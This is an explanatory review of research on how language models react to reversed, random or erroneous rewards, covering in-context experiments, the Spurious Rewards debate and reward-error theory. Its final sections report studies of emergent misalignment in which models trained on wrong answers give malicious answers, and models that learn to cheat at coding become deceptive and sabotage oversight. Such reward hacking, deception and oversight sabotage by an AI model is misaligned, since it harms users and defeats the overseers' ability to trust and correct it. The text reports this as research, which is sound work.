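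Kwon and colleagues report that the largest effect of a reward, found by comparing a reversed reward with no reward, is about 14% of the effect of showing the attempt at all. By their own figures, the difference between a reversed reward and a true one is larger, but still only about 27% of the effect of showing the attempt. Shuffling the middle lines of the earlier programs barely changed the average score on MBPP+, which was 0.243 compared with 0.245 for intact programs, while showing attempts at a different problem cut it to 0.122. The researchers conclude that the model mainly imitates the form of relevant attempts and learns little from their rewards.

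That is a habit from earlier training, and neither planning nor a bonus would explain it. A planner that believed all its attempts had failed would have had good reason to try something else. But the experiment reversed only the feedback. The prompt still asked for a working program, so a model that recognises a correct program may reasonably ignore a label of 10%. The format of the reward also matters. When the researchers replaced the ScienceWorld scores with words such as "failure" and "partial success", models did worse with reversed rewards than with true ones. None of the models tested is known to have more than 100 billion parameters.

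*TR-ICRL* (2026) found a clearer drop in accuracy with the smaller model Qwen2.5-7B, which consistently scored lower with false reward messages than with real ones, though still above the baseline. One reason the paper offers is that on questions the model always gets wrong, a message that its answer is wrong is true even if the program sent it for no good reason, and it can make the model reconsider. The experiment measured accuracy, not exploration.

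### Agents trained to expect reversals

The models in those experiments had not been trained specifically to use rewards in a record. A network with memory can learn to do this through training, as in Gwern's example of two arms that swap payoffs. In *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016), Jane Wang and colleagues trained such networks on slot machines, including some whose payoffs changed over time, and found that the networks kept adjusting their choices after training ended.

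Switching arms after a reversal is not always exploration, however. Suppose one arm pays 80% of the time and the other 20%, and they swap places with probability 0.05 after each pull. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that the left arm is now the good one. After a loss on that arm, its new probability is

$$q' = 0.95\,x + 0.05\,(1-x), \qquad x = \frac{0.2\,q}{0.2\,q + 0.8\,(1-q)}$$

After a long run of wins on the left arm, $q$ settles at about 0.93. One loss lowers it to 0.75 and a second to 0.44, so the agent should switch after two losses in a row. A win on the right arm would lower $q$ by the same amount as a loss on the left. Because both arms give the same information, the agent never has to give up reward to learn, and always pulling the arm that looks better is optimal.

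Exploration becomes necessary if the arms change independently. An arm that the agent abandoned may since have improved, and the agent can find out only by pulling it again. If a network learns from the task reward alone to make such checks, the habit approximates planning, like the policies with memory described earlier. The habit depends on changes having been common in training, because rechecking arms on stable machines would not have increased the reward.

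### Random rewards that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that training a model's weights on a useless reward can still teach it something, which we would not expect. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the MATH-500 benchmark, where it scored 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
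|---|---|
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

In the third row's experiment, the researchers picked problems where the model's most common answer was wrong and rewarded only that answer. This is not a sign flip, because every other wrong answer earned nothing. They suggest that many of the rewarded answers were close to correct, and that the model still had to reason its way to a definite answer.

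Models from other families, Llama and OLMo, mostly improved little or got worse when trained with random or incorrect rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference partly to what they call code reasoning, in which the model writes a Python program and predicts its output without running it. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, and 61% of those answers were correct, compared with 28% of the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers using code reasoning to over 95%. To test whether code reasoning itself helps, the researchers made each model begin its answer with a sentence about using Python.

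| Model | Answers with code before training | Normal accuracy | Accuracy when made to use code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 36.8% | 15.2% |

A useful habit was therefore already present in one model and absent or harmful in the others, but this doesn't explain why random rewards would strengthen it. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far training can move a token's probability before the model writes new answers. With the usual limits, once a token's probability has risen 20% from its starting value, clipping blocks further increases but still lets training lower it. Once the probability has fallen 20%, clipping blocks further decreases but still lets training raise it. Between the limits, random rewards raise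 and lower the probability equally often, so their effects cancel out on average. But a token that starts above 83% can't rise by 20%, because no probability exceeds 100%. Only the lower limit can affect such a token, so clipping blocks some decreases but no increases, and the token becomes likelier on average.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the ordinary part has a random direction. Its total therefore grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from a consistent bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias 17 times smaller could match it after about 290 updates. Their experiments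 are better evidence, since accuracy often rose without clipping and could fall with it.

Chen and colleagues also tracked entropy, a direct measure of one aspect of exploration. Under random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. A reward that carries no information can therefore make a model's outputs more or less varied, depending on whether the training algorithm uses clipping, which has nothing to do with any goal.

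They propose that strong models gain more because random rewards do them less damage. If $n$ of $G$ answers to a problem are correct, the expected loss of useful signal is

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the formula gives 4 if half are correct and 0.94 if 15 are. But the same formula gives the useful signal from true rewards, so random rewards leave an expected signal of zero in both cases. The formula helps explain why strong models train more steadily, but not why they improve. Chen and colleagues also found gains outside the Qwen2.5-Math models. Without clipping, the accuracy of a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps. Around step 150, its training became unstable and its accuracy dropped sharply.

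A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems in training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time. Llama3.1-8B did so 3.8% of the time. Neither model reproduced any problems from a benchmark published after both models. When Wu and colleagues trained on newly generated arithmetic, correct rewards steadily improved performance, but random ones did not reliably improve it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributes a switch from reasoning to memorised answers to specific layers of the network.

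Some of the gain may also be an artefact of a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much higher without the chat format used in the training runs, and that much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to that level. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

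*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the dispute open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings. Contamination probably explains much of the result on MATH-500. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, the rewards that ignored the correct answer changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. But contamination can't easily explain the whole result. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) continued training a partly trained OLMo-2 model, using random rewards and strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that the instruction elicits useful behaviour and that some random updates happen to reinforce it.

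All of these explanations involve something the model could already do. Random sampling made the answers vary, no bonus rewarded that variety, and the results can be explained without assuming that the model explored as a means to a goal. Except for the entropy measurements, the studies mainly measured performance.

### Which errors help and which do harm

A wrong reward is sometimes better for learning than the right one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) classifies reward errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises. In the paper's simplest case, each output has its own logit, and training follows the same rule as in the earlier three-action example, where the policy got stuck on the second-best action.

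An error in an output's reward is usually benign if the output still scores below the initial average, because it would lose probability anyway. The exception is an error that gives the best output such a low score. An error is also benign if the model hardly ever produces the output, because each output's update is multiplied by its probability. Overrating a bad output can do harm even if a better output has a higher reward, because the bad output may gain probability for a long time.

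The beneficial errors give too low a reward to a mediocre output that is more likely than the best one. In the three-action example, suppose an error lowers the second-best action's reward from 0.9 to 0.

| Action | Probability | True reward | Rate of change of logit with true rewards | Rate with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.0085 | 0.0090 |
| Second-best | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.0376 | −0.0052 |
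| Worst | 0.94 | 0.1 | −0.0461 | −0.0038 |

The second-best action gains probability fastest when the rewards are true, but only the best action gains probability when they contain the error. Shang and colleagues conclude that partial credit can slow training if the model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

Reversing all three rewards would not help in this way, because the policy already takes the worst action 94% of the time, and that action would then have the highest reward. The theory also uses exact averages, so it leaves out the problem of finding a rare output by sampling.

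### Rewarding every wrong answer

Wu and colleagues did run a true sign flip, giving correct answers 0 and wrong ones 1. On their new arithmetic problems, performance collapsed quickly. They describe this as an erosion of the model's mathematical reasoning, but the reward does not make that clear. For an answer $a$ to a problem whose solution is $b$, their ordinary reward was approximately

$$r = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|},\,1\right)$$

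If the solution is 100, answering 101 earns 0.495 and answering 200 earns nothing. Under the reversed reward, $1-r$, those answers earn 0.505 and 1. The model can therefore get nearly the full reward by guessing wildly, without calculating. Successful training on the reversed reward should produce the falling scores, which don't show whether the model had lost the ability to calculate or merely stopped using it. The experiment also didn't measure exploration, and the flipped task requires little of it because almost any number is a wrong answer.

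Training a model to be wrong can also change how it behaves elsewhere. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used reinforcement learning on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. A second model graded its answers and rewarded either insecure code or inaccurate advice on health, law or car maintenance. Control models earned reward for accurate answers.

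All the models trained to be wrong eventually got close to the maximum reward, except one trained on health advice. As training went on, the models gave more malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. This effect was stronger in a version of o3-mini that had not had safety training. Later in training the answers became less coherent, so the researchers measured the models' behavior at the last point where fewer than 5% of answers were incoherent.

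The models' written reasoning offers a clue to the cause. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, whereas models trained on wrong answers more often mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy persona". In a related experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on bad advice and found an internal feature that controlled much of the misconduct. This feature is active in text by morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a shorter account of the work, suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave in other situations.

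This explanation again relies on something the model learned before the corrupted training began. A reward is only a number, so the idea of a villain must have come from the model. In the GPT-2 accident, too, reversed training strengthened a kind of text that the model could already write. The o3-mini experiment measured conduct, coherence and reward, but did not test exploration. The high rewards show that the models could still learn, but do not measure their general ability.

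Other ways of rewarding bad behaviour have had less consistent effects. *Persona Features* also reports that models trained to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, without becoming broadly malicious. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit flaws in their scoring but showed little wider misconduct. Researchers at Anthropic, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, did find broader misalignment after a model learned such exploits. The misalignment disappeared when the training prompts presented the exploits as acceptable, even though the model still learned them. So the effect on conduct seems to depend on both the reward and what the rewarded behaviour implies about the model.

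Earlier training can also make a model harder to corrupt. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5% of one model's reinforcement learning to rewarding traits such as truthfulness and caution. When they later trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, its behaviour in other tests worsened less than a comparison model's. The researchers have not yet isolated the cause, but the result fits the earlier calculation, in which longer correct training made a habit slower to reverse.

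Reversing such damage can be quick. Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. About 120 secure examples were enough to remove nearly all its malicious answers. They used examples, not rewards, so it is uncertain whether correcting the sign of a reward would undo the change as fast.
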